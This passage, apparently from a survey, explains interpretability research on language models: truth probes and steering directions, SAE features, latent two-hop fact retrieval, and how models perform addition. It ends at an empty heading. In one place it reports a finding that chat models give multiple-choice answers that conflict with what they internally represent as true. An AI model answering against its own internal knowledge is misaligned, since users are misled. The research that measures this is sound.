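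Some of the difference between true and false statements is also specific to a topic. After the researchers removed both directions from the activations, a classifier could still learn to separate true from false statements about cities, but it no longer worked on other topics. The researchers conclude that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions, and that other kinds of statement may reveal more. They did not test whether changing either direction affects the model's answers.

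### Making a model answer more truthfully

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained one probe for each attention head of LLaMA-7B to separate true from false answers to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions written to elicit common misconceptions. The probe on the best head, in layer 14, reached 83.3 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A probe on all the heads together reached only 84.4 percent.

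While the model wrote its answers, they shifted the outputs of the 48 best heads in the direction of truth. They scored the answers by multiplying the share that were true by the share that were informative, because a model that always replied "I have no comment" would be perfectly truthful. With directions computed from a small sample of the questions, the score rose from 30.5 to 43.5 percent. In Alpaca, a version of the model trained to follow instructions, it rose from 32.5 to 65.1 percent, with directions computed from more questions.

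Putting example questions and answers in the prompt alone raised LLaMA-7B's score to 49.5 percent, and adding the activation shift raised it to 51.4. The shift was 15 times the standard deviation of each head's activations along the direction, far outside their normal range. On other benchmarks, shifting activations along the same directions raised multiple-choice accuracy from 46.6 to 51.3 percent on questions typed into Google and from 89.6 to 91.1 percent on trivia. Wang and Veitch later found that well-trained edits to random heads often worked as well, so the results don't show that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads.

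Zou and colleagues compared two ways of choosing LLaMA-2 chat models' answers on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. The standard method, which picks the answer to which the model gives the highest probability, was right for an average of 32.3 percent of questions across three model sizes. Picking the answer that scored highest along a PCA direction was right for 57 to 61 percent, depending on the examples used to find the direction.

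The researchers attribute most of the gap to dishonesty, meaning that the models give answers that conflict with what they represent as true. Another explanation is that the standard procedure favors familiar text, including familiar misconceptions. Prompting the models to rate each answer's truthfulness in words was enough to raise the average to 47.2 percent, without access to activations.

Adding the direction to the activations helped much less. Accuracy rose from 31.0 to 34.1 percent in the smallest model and from 35.9 to 42.4 percent in the next. The researchers then computed a new vector for every input, as the difference between the model's activations when it was told to answer truthfully and when it was told to answer untruthfully. This raised accuracy in the two models to 47.9 and 54.0 percent, but took more than three times as much computation.

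### Why a direction that predicts may not control

One reason is that the direction that best separates two groups may not be the direction in which they differ. Marks and Tegmark illustrate this with a second property that varies independently of truth but whose direction in activation space is not orthogonal to truth's. In the invented numbers below, truth adds or subtracts (1, 0), and the second property, which could be the sentence's formality, adds some multiple of (1, 1).

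| Amount of the second property | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | (−1, −2) | (−3, −2) |
| 0 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 2 | (3, 2) | (1, 2) |

The difference of means is (2, 0), which recovers the direction of truth but is a poor classifier, because the first coordinate also depends on formality. With a threshold of zero, it gets only four of the six statements right. A probe would instead learn the direction (1, −1), which subtracts the second coordinate from the first. This cancels formality and gives 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one.

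Suppose that later layers use only the first coordinate to determine whether a statement is true. Adding (2, 0) to the average false statement moves it from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), the average true statement. Adding (1, −1) instead moves it to (0, −1), which is enough for the probe to classify it as true. But the first coordinate has moved only halfway, so the later layers favor neither true nor false.

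Marks and Tegmark observed a gap of this kind. They computed directions from other statements, added or subtracted them at the end of statements about Spanish words, and measured how far the model's label moved. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements as true with as much confidence as it did true ones, or the reverse.

| Examples used | Direction | False to true, 13B | True to false, 13B | False to true, 70B | True to false, 70B |
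|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Probe | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Probe | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Probe | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

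Probes and differences of means classified these statements about equally well, but in the smaller model the probes barely changed the labels. In the larger model, most of the gap between the two methods disappeared for directions computed from true and false statements. Li and colleagues found a similar difference in LLaMA-7B. Shifting the heads along the difference of means gave a TruthfulQA score of 42.3 percent, compared with 34.8 percent for the probes' directions and 31.2 percent for a random direction, which was hardly more than with no shift.

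The last rows of the table show that a direction can also control a model's output without accurately predicting truth. The difference of means between likely and unlikely text is generally a poor detector of truth, yet it moved false statements 70 percent of the way to "true" in the smaller model. This may be because truth and probability are strongly correlated for statements about Spanish words, but Marks and Tegmark list the result among those they could not explain.

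Geometry is only part of the explanation, since a probe can also rely on information that no later component uses. A direction can also steer the output without being necessary. Zou and colleagues studied how a model represents the pleasantness of situations. A direction computed from contrasting prompts predicted and steered well, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. In the same experiment, a logistic regression probe predicted best but had almost no effect on what the model wrote.

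### Directions and SAE features compared

Each SAE feature also has a direction, which researchers can use to detect or steer in the same way. Researchers built *AxBench* (2025), a steering benchmark, by having a language model answer instructions both normally and in a way that brought in a given concept. They found that simple baselines, including the difference of means, steered models better than SAE features did.

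As with DAS, the comparison isn't quite equal, because the difference of means uses examples of the chosen concept and the SAE does not. A fairer test would use labelled examples to choose the SAE feature, as *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) did with a supervised procedure for selecting and labelling features. With this procedure, SAEs came close to the benchmark's reference result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small matrices added to the model.

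The choice of feature therefore matters a great deal. Here too, a feature can predict that a text is about a concept without being good for steering the model towards it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), in which Arad, Mueller and Belinkov distinguish input features from output features, gives each feature two scores. Both start from the tokens that the feature's direction most promotes. The input score measures how well these tokens match the text on which the feature is active, and the output score measures how well they match the feature's effect on what the model writes. Features with high input scores were relatively ineffective for steering, even when they looked relevant to the concept. The experiments covered only Gemma 2 models and one feature at a time.

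*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the features most strongly associated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering it. Features whose directions resemble that of a probe tended to steer comparably well, which suggests adding them to the set. But a researcher who uses a probe's direction to choose SAE features could already steer with that direction. The SAE dictionary would then need to be useful in some other way, for example by showing which parts of the direction produce the steering effect.

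Combining many features may help more. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) built steering vectors to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ask one of seven kinds of question, such as questions about causes or about alternatives. The vectors were built from statistics on how often features are active in different sets of text, without first interpreting the features. At the best setting, a judging model classified more than 90 percent of the questions as the intended kind for four of the seven kinds. For most kinds, steering also worked better than prompting, but stronger steering made the questions less fluent. The final vector is again a single direction computed from contrasting texts, although the SAE helped to construct it.

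Detection allows a more straightforward comparison because both methods can use labelled examples. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on SAE features and on ordinary activations under difficult conditions, such as few examples or some wrong labels. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. An SAE therefore seems to add little accuracy when a researcher already knows the property and has examples of it.

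### The facts behind the mark

A truth direction describes how a model marks a statement as true or false, but not where it stores the relevant fact. To mark "Paris is in Japan" as false, the model has to use something it learned about Paris. But the same direction applies to statements about cities and statements about Spanish words, so it can't contain the name of the right country. Intervening at the full stop also can't change how the model processed the city's name, because attention passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones.

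Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show how memorised facts and a truth direction could arise separately. They trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. In such text, recognising that the earlier statements are false helps to predict the next one. The network memorised individual facts within a few training steps, but took much longer to learn to separate true from false along a line. Experiments on pretrained models supported the idea that this kind of text encourages a truth direction, but the evidence for the two-stage timing comes from the small network.

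A linear readout of the fact itself has to produce a different answer for each subject. Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for one in the step from the enriched state of a subject to the model's answer. For a relation such as "is located in", they approximate all the layers in between with

o ≈ βWs + b

where s is the state at the subject's last token in some middle layer and o is the final state from which the model predicts the object. The matrix W and the vector b belong to the relation and are the same for every subject. The number β, which is greater than 1, corrects a tendency to underestimate the size of the change.

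The researchers found W by calculating how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly, then averaging the results over eight examples. If the map is a good description, applying it to the state for "Space Needle", which was not among the eight examples, should give "Seattle". The map also works in reverse. To make the model answer "guitar" for the trumpeter Miles Davis, they used W to calculate what to add to the state for his name so that the output would match that for Cat Stevens, a guitarist.

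The test covered 47 relations in GPT-J, using only facts that the model completed correctly. For 48 percent of the relations, the map from subject to object gave the same answer as the full model for most subjects. It did worse when applied to the subject's initial vector, before the early layers had enriched it. Replacing the matrix with a single vector added to every subject also gave worse results, so a direction alone is usually not enough to get from a subject to its object. The test counted only the first token of each answer, which makes it somewhat easier to pass.

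For other relations, such as that between a company and its chief executive, the map's answer often differed from the model's. GPT-J had answered these questions correctly, so it had the knowledge, but no single linear map of this kind could extract it from the company's name. Recalling two facts that look alike can therefore require different kinds of computation.

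## Combining two facts in one pass: Dallas, Texas and Austin

A *two-hop* question requires two facts in succession. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person would recall that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call the unnamed entity in the middle, here Texas, the *bridge*. A language model can produce "Austin" in a single *forward pass*, one trip through its layers, without first writing "Texas", so any intermediate step must happen inside the network.

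### A step or a shortcut

The right answer doesn't show that the model first identified Texas. Dallas and Austin often appear in the same texts, so some component might directly promote "Austin" when a prompt contains "Dallas" and "capital". Shortcuts like this could be one reason why editing a fact in a model often fails to change the facts that follow from it. If a researcher changed the weights to place Dallas in Oklahoma, a model that relied on the shortcut would still answer "Austin" instead of "Oklahoma City".

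Finding "Texas" in the activations doesn't show that the model uses it to reach "Austin", because subject enrichment could put it there in any sentence about Dallas, even one about its football team. Replacing the model's representation of Texas with one of California, while leaving "Dallas" in the prompt, would be a better test. If the model uses the state as an intermediate step, it should answer "Sacramento". The replacement should also work at earlier layers than directly replacing Austin with Sacramento. Otherwise, it may have worked only because the representation of the state already contained part of the answer. A model can also combine this two-step route with a direct association between Dallas and Austin, since contributions to the residual stream add up.

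### Looking for each hop separately

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested LLaMA-2 models on 45,595 questions of 52 types. One question was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder. To test the first hop, they took the residual stream at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'", applied the model's final conversion step, and recorded the log probability of the first token of Wonder's name. They then scored Wonder's name again with "the singer of 'Thriller'" in the question instead. In the later layers, the score was higher with the right song in about 70 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent by chance.

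For the second hop, they altered the activations to raise that score and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened in about 60 percent of cases. On average, both effects occurred in about 40 percent of cases, which is above the chance level of 25 percent but close to the 42 percent (0.7 × 0.6) expected if the two effects were unrelated. The results varied widely by question type. For up to 23 percent of the types, Yang and colleagues found evidence of both hops in more than 80 percent of cases.

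Evidence for the first hop grew stronger in larger models, but evidence for the second hardly changed, so a model might identify the bridge entity and still fail to use it.

### Hopping too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) proposed a reason in *Hopping Too Late*, after first removing questions that a model could answer from only part of the wording. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they also tried "The spouse of Imagine is" and "The spouse of the performer is", and discarded the question if either produced "Yoko Ono". The equivalent prompts for Dallas would be "the capital of Dallas is" and "the capital of the state is". This filter catches shortcuts that need only part of the question, but not those that depend on the whole phrase.

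They used Patchscopes, a form of activation patching, to find the bridge, John Lennon. They copied the state at "Imagine" into a separate prompt that gives short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ends with a placeholder. If the model then wrote about Lennon, they counted the bridge as present in the copied state. They used the same method at the last token of the question to look for the final answer. The table gives the average layer at which the bridge and the answer first appeared.

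| Model | Number of layers | Bridge, when the model answered correctly | Bridge, when it answered wrongly | Final answer, when it answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

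In every model, the bridge appeared before the answer. For the wrongly answered questions, the model could answer each half separately but failed to combine the two facts. The bridge appeared up to three layers later for these questions than for correctly answered ones in four of the six models, and slightly earlier in the other two.

The method found the bridge in only 41 to 78 percent of questions, and the averages exclude the rest. The method may also place the bridge at too early a layer, because the layers after the copy keep processing the state and might derive "John Lennon" from one that encoded only "the performer of Imagine".

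Biran and colleagues suggest that some failures occur because the model completes the first step too late. Suppose that the fact about Lennon's wife is stored only in layer 8, which is early enough for the simple question "The spouse of John Lennon is". If the model doesn't identify Lennon until layer 12 when answering the two-hop question, the computation has already passed layer 8 and can't return to it to retrieve the fact.

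They tested this idea with a procedure they call *back-patching*. They copied the state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same token and let the model continue from there. In the invented example, copying the state from layer 12 into layer 6 would let layer 8 run again with Lennon already identified. The procedure adds no training and no information from outside the prompt. At least one such copy led to the right answer in up to 66 percent of the questions the model had answered wrongly.

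The 66 percent figure comes from picking the best pair of layers for each question. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and copying between some of them could produce the right answer by luck. Back-patching therefore shows that many failures can be corrected using what the model has already computed, but 66 percent is probably too high an estimate of the share of failures due to timing.

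### Facts learned separately

Researchers can't easily tell whether a pretrained model saw a question's subject and answer together in training. Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, avoided this problem by training 12-layer transformers from scratch on facts about 1,000 invented entities. The training data included every individual fact, but multi-step questions about only 90 percent of the entities. When tested on two-step questions about the other 10 percent, models trained to answer directly got none right, while models trained to write the intermediate step first got all of them right.

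Hopping too late would explain this result. Learning a single fact may store it only in early layers. Practice with two-step questions could put a second copy in later layers, where the second hop needs it, but only for the entities in those questions. A model that writes the bridge down doesn't need the second copy, because the written word enters at the first layer like any other token. This is an inference, because the accuracy scores don't show where the networks stored their facts. The inference is compatible with the conjecture by Meng and colleagues about the middle layers, because a fact that could be stored in any of them may still be stored in only one.

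*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) tested pretrained models on questions chosen to rule out shortcuts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o combined facts in only about 8 percent of cases overall. The rate was above 80 percent when the bridge was a country and about 6 percent when it was a year. One possible reason is that ordinary text often uses a country as an intermediate step to its capital or language, which could lead models to store facts about countries in later layers too. The same may be true of American states, which would make Dallas an unusually easy example.

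### From features to an attribution graph

Patchscopes can show that a state contains the bridge, but neither it nor an SAE shows how the bridge contributes to the answer. An SAE reconstructs an activation, whereas a *transcoder* predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, using a small number of active features. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) used *cross-layer transcoders*, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to MLP outputs at several later layers. Replacing all the MLP layers with these transcoders gives a *replacement model*.

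Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder of 30 million features. For each prompt, they built an *attribution graph* in five steps:

1. They ran the original model on the prompt and reused its attention weights in the replacement model.
2. They added an *error node* wherever the transcoder's output differed from that of the real MLP layer. This makes up for the difference, but nobody can interpret what an error node contains.
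3. They calculated how much each active feature contributes to each later one. Once the attention weights are fixed, this is the first feature's activation multiplied by the strength of the connection. If a Texas feature has an activation of 3 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a strength of 0.5, it contributes 1.5.
4. They removed the features and connections that had little influence on the answer.
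5. They labelled the remaining features and grouped related ones by hand, for example into a "Texas" group.

In the graph for "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the Dallas features activate the Texas features. The word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals in general. These features and the Texas features then both promote "Austin". The graph also contains a path from Dallas to Austin that doesn't pass through Texas.

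A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it by changing features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the group of features for capitals, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the capital features instead, the model's answers were no longer capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from the same question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas".

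The last experiment is the strongest evidence for a real intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not lead the model to output "Sacramento". It doesn't show how much that link normally contributes to the answer, since a strong enough California signal could override it. The researchers also found that replacing Texas with a place that isn't an American state sometimes required a larger change to the features.

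### How far to trust the graph

The replacement model reproduces the original only approximately, and some of the computation may be hidden in the error nodes. Because the replacement model copies the original's attention weights, the graph also doesn't explain why the model attended to one token and not another. For example, it can trace information about Texas to the end of the sentence, but it can't show why the attention heads moved it there.

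Some of the tests are also less independent of the graph than they appear. When Lindsey and colleagues changed a group of features, they held activations at the altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on other features before that layer were bound to match the graph. They therefore gave most weight to changes in the model's output, which the procedure doesn't force to match.

Lindsey and colleagues chose the Dallas example from the prompts where their method worked. They report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The experiment shows that the model can combine two facts in a single pass, but not how often it does so.

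### Reading unspoken words with the Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested intermediate steps on more questions and in newer Claude models. They used a method they call the *Jacobian lens* to compute a direction for each token in the vocabulary.

A small change to the residual stream at one layer causes changes in the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. The *Jacobian* is the matrix that converts the first change into the second, as long as the change is small. Hernandez and colleagues had used the same mathematics to describe single relations, such as a musician's instrument. Gurnee and colleagues instead averaged the Jacobian over many token positions in 1,000 samples of ordinary text. This gives one matrix J for each layer, which they use to read an activation h:

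readout = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step, W converts a final state into logits, and softmax turns those logits into probabilities. The highest-ranked tokens are the ones the activation tends to make the model say at some point.

The averaging separates what an activation means in general from its effect in one sentence. Suppose a push along one direction raises the logit of "spider" by 2 in one text and by 4 in another, an average of 3. A push along a second direction raises the logit of "eight" by 6 in a question about spiders' legs but has no effect in nine other texts, an average of 0.6. The lens would associate the first direction with "spider" much more strongly than the second with "eight".

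Whether an intermediate step is visible can depend on the readout. For one two-hop question, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively later layers. The *tuned lens*, an older method trained to match the model's final prediction, gave "red" from early on and ranked "Mars" lower. The *logit lens*, which applies the model's final conversion step directly, showed "Mars" only in later layers. Yang and colleagues used the logit lens, so they may have missed bridges in earlier layers.

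### Swapping the bridge

To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers swapped the amounts of two of them in an activation and left everything else unchanged. Suppose that "spider" has the direction (1, 0, 0), "ant" has (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is (2, 0, 5). The activation contains 2 units of "spider", none of "ant", and 5 of something unrelated. The swap replaces the 2 units of "spider" with 2 units of "ant", which gives (1.2, 1.6, 5). Swapping "spider" and "ant" while the model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" changed its top answer from 8 to 6.

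On 50 two-hop questions, swapping the bridge produced the corresponding new answer in 54 percent of cases in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A failed swap could mean the model used a shortcut, or only that the direction didn't match the model's own representation of the bridge. The successful swaps took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than direct swaps of the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" swap worked only because its direction already contained some of "eight".

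The researchers also computed a direction for each bridge from examples. They took the average activation for prompts that implied that bridge and subtracted the average for all bridges. They then split this direction into a part that a few Jacobian directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10 to 15 percent of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 percent, and in only 6 percent when the researchers prevented later layers from rebuilding the first part. Most of a direction computed from examples can therefore have little to do with how the model reaches its answer.

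Removing the strongest Jacobian directions at every token, over a wide range of layers, reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to nearly zero. It hardly changed accuracy on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. But the model also did much worse at trivia and translation, so these directions aren't used only for combining facts.

A useful intermediate step should also work with different second hops. The researchers swapped one country for another in questions about capitals, languages and continents, and ran similar tests with months, animals and numbers. The swaps produced the correct new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when applied at double strength. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the readout.

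### Limits and replies

Each Jacobian direction stands for one token, so the lens has trouble with names that span several tokens. When the bridge was "photosynthesis", it found only the fragment "phot". The researchers also computed directions for whole words from passages that lead up to them. Using these to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But this method sometimes picked up the final answer instead of the bridge, much as the tuned lens does.

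The lens also detects little meaningful content in the first third of the layers. On questions answered correctly, Biran and colleagues found the bridge between 14 and 34 percent of the way through their models. Gurnee and colleagues report that the useful range starts at about 38 percent in Sonnet 4.5. The gap may be due to differences between the models, or to later layers completing the first hop during Patchscopes. Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge that the early layers may contain such concepts in a form their lens can't detect.

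*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* takes its title from global workspace theory, which explains conscious access in the brain as the broadcasting of selected information to many specialised processes. Anthropic's *External commentary* on the paper introduces replies from invited experts, including *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped to develop the theory. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the method, concludes that the findings don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences. The evidence that Claude uses an unspoken "spider" to count legs doesn't depend on whether it has them.

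### The intermediate step under each method

Patching showed the order of the two hops and gave a possible reason for failures, but it didn't show how the bridge led to the answer. The transcoder features showed those connections, including a shortcut that a successful swap alone wouldn't reveal, but only for a hand-picked prompt. The Jacobian directions let researchers repeat the swap across dozens of questions, but required treating the bridge as a single word.

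The timing results come from LLaMA and Pythia, while the successful swaps come from Claude, so it is still unclear whether Claude also identifies the bridge too late when it fails to combine two facts it has.

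## Adding two numbers

When a language model completes "36 + 59 =" with "95", it may be recalling a memorised association, as it does with the Space Needle and Seattle, or carrying out a procedure that also works for pairs it has never seen. There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, so a large model could plausibly store every sum. Researchers have looked for evidence of recall or calculation in layers, single neurons, transcoder features and the geometry of the residual stream.

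### Where the result enters the residual stream

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, traced GPT-J with questions such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?". They replaced activations with those from the same question with different numbers, rather than adding noise, and measured how far the model's probabilities moved towards the other question's answer.

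The components with large effects were the first MLP layer at the tokens of the two numbers and, at the last token of the prompt, attention in layers 11–18 and the MLP layers around layer 20. Changing the operation, for example from a sum to a product, gave a similar pattern. The researchers concluded that attention carries the numbers and the operation to the last token, where MLP layers produce the result.

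To check this, they repeated the experiment with pairs of questions that have the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A component that carries the numbers should still have an effect, but one that carries the result should not. The attention effects hardly changed, while the effect of the late MLP layers nearly disappeared. The table shows the share of GPT-J's total MLP effect, measured on a logarithmic scale, that came from the second half of the layers at the last token.

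| Task | Share from late MLP layers |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic, different answers | 40.2% |
| Arithmetic, same answer | 4.4% |
| Finding a number stated in the prompt | 8.7% |
| Recalling a fact | 4.2% |

Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic showed the same drop when the answer stayed fixed. For factual recall, the main effect was in early MLP layers at the subject, as in Meng and colleagues' experiments. In layer 19, 9 to 10 percent of the 400 MLP output coordinates most important for arithmetic were also among the 400 most important for facts, about what would be expected by chance.

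Arithmetic therefore uses a different route from facts about a named subject. But a memorised table of sums could also be stored in late MLP layers, so the location doesn't show whether the model calculates a sum or recalls it.

### A collection of narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined the neurons in those layers, mainly in Llama3-8B. They first used patching to select a few attention heads and most of the MLP layers. When they replaced the activations of all other heads and MLP layers with averages, the model kept 96 percent of its performance, measured by the logit of the right answer. In each of the last 16 layers, about 200 MLP neurons (1.5 percent) were enough for good performance.

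The researchers then plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers. Many neurons showed a simple pattern. One in layer 24 responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and its value vector promoted the numbers in that range. Others responded to results with a certain remainder, or to problems with two equal numbers. The researchers matched 91 percent of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule. They chose the kinds of rule themselves and accepted a match when the overlap exceeded 60 percent, so a matched neuron may not follow its rule exactly.

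They call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics". The invented logits below show how three such heuristics could pick out the answer to 36 + 59.

| Candidate | Sum is from 90 to 99 | Sum ends in 5 | Sum is odd | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 94 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 95 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 97 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 105 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

If the model works this way, removing a rule should mainly reduce accuracy on the problems it applies to. The researchers set all the neurons for one rule to zero and tested the model on problems it had answered correctly. Accuracy on problems covered by the rule fell by an average of 29 points from about 95 percent, a larger drop than on other problems. The model still got many answers right, partly because other rules also supported them. Removing neurons from several rules that applied to a problem lowered accuracy much more than removing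 the same number from unrelated rules. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

When Llama3-8B got a problem wrong, the matching neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker than when it got one right. Missing rules didn't explain the mistakes, since the problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average.

The rules also seem to hold when the notation changes. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared how three Llama 3 models handle problems written in symbols, words and code. The neurons' rules mostly stayed the same across all three forms, though less so for division.

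### Addition as rotation

A rule such as "the sum ends in 5" repeats every ten numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found similar repetition in how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent the numbers themselves. As the number at a token goes up, one part of the residual stream changes steadily, while other parts go round in circles. They approximate the state for a number a as

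h(a) ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …]

where T, the *period*, takes the values 2, 5, 10 and 100. The list in brackets therefore has nine entries, and the fitted matrix C turns them into a vector in the residual stream. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, like a spiral staircase, and the researchers call the version with four circles a generalised helix.

A model could add numbers on a circle by adding their angles, much as six hours after nine o'clock is three o'clock. On a circle with a period of 10, each step of one is 36 degrees. The number 36 is therefore at 216 degrees, the same angle as 6, and 59 is at 324 degrees, the same angle as 9. The two angles add up to 540 degrees, or 180 degrees after subtracting a full turn, which is the angle of 5, the last digit of 95. The other circles provide different information about the same sum.

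| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | Information about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

In principle, the last circle alone could give 95, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a slightly inaccurate reading would give 94 or 96. The circle with period 10 separates neighbouring digits by 36 degrees, so it can distinguish 95 from 94 and 96.

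To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it an addition problem and replaced the state at the first number with the state for a different number. At the best layer, the other number's real state raised the logit of the corresponding answer by 8.34. A state calculated from the helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a PCA description of the same size and 3.09 for a polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect. For multiplication by 1.5, however, the helix did worse than PCA, which suggests the representation of a number includes more than the helix.

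They propose that GPT-J adds in the following steps:

1. The model represents each number as a helix at its own token.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. MLP layers 14–18 construct the helix for the sum.
4. MLP layers 19–27 convert that helix into logits for the answer.

This closely fits the earlier patching results. When Stolfo and colleagues kept the answer fixed, the largest remaining MLP effects were in layers 14–18, as expected if those layers are still reading the two original numbers.

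The third step is the least understood. Adding two vectors of equal length gives a vector that points halfway between them. For 216 and 324 degrees, the result points to 270 degrees instead of the required 180. Getting the right angle takes multiplication, as in the identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP layers use such identities, but could not isolate the calculation. Some small networks trained on remainders instead start from the halfway angle and double it, so finding a circle before and after the calculation doesn't show which method a model uses.

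### Why a circle needs two directions

A truth direction can reduce a statement to one score, but specifying a position on a circle takes two numbers, such as its cosine and sine. On the circle with period 10, the digit 3 is at 108 degrees and the digit 7 at 252 degrees. Both have a cosine of −0.31, so a direction that measures only the cosine can't distinguish them. Their sines differ, at 0.95 for 3 and −0.95 for 7.

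In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) explain why treating the cosine and sine as two separate one-dimensional features misses how they depend on each other. They call a multi-dimensional feature *irreducible* if no rotation or shift of its axes splits it into parts that vary independently or that are never active together. Latitude and longitude are their example of parts that could vary independently, and breeds of dog are an example of properties that don't occur together. A circle fits neither case, because if the cosine is −0.31, for example, the sine has to be 0.95 or −0.95.

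This is a problem for SAEs, which describe activations with single directions. Two dictionary entries could cover the plane of a circle, but both would have to be active for most points on it. The sparsity penalty instead encourages the SAE to learn many entries that point to different parts of the circle. Each may look like a separate concept, such as "Monday", although the model uses them as positions on one circle.

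Engels and colleagues recovered such shapes by grouping SAE entries with similar directions. They found circles for days, months and years in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B. They then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". In the early layers, changing only the day's position on the circle, with the rest of the state set to its average, had almost the same effect as replacing the whole state. GPT-2 answered only 8 of 49 such questions correctly despite having the circle, so a model can represent days in a suitable form without having a procedure that uses it. The researchers found few other interpretable features of this kind and could not tell whether such features are rare or their search missed them.

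### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

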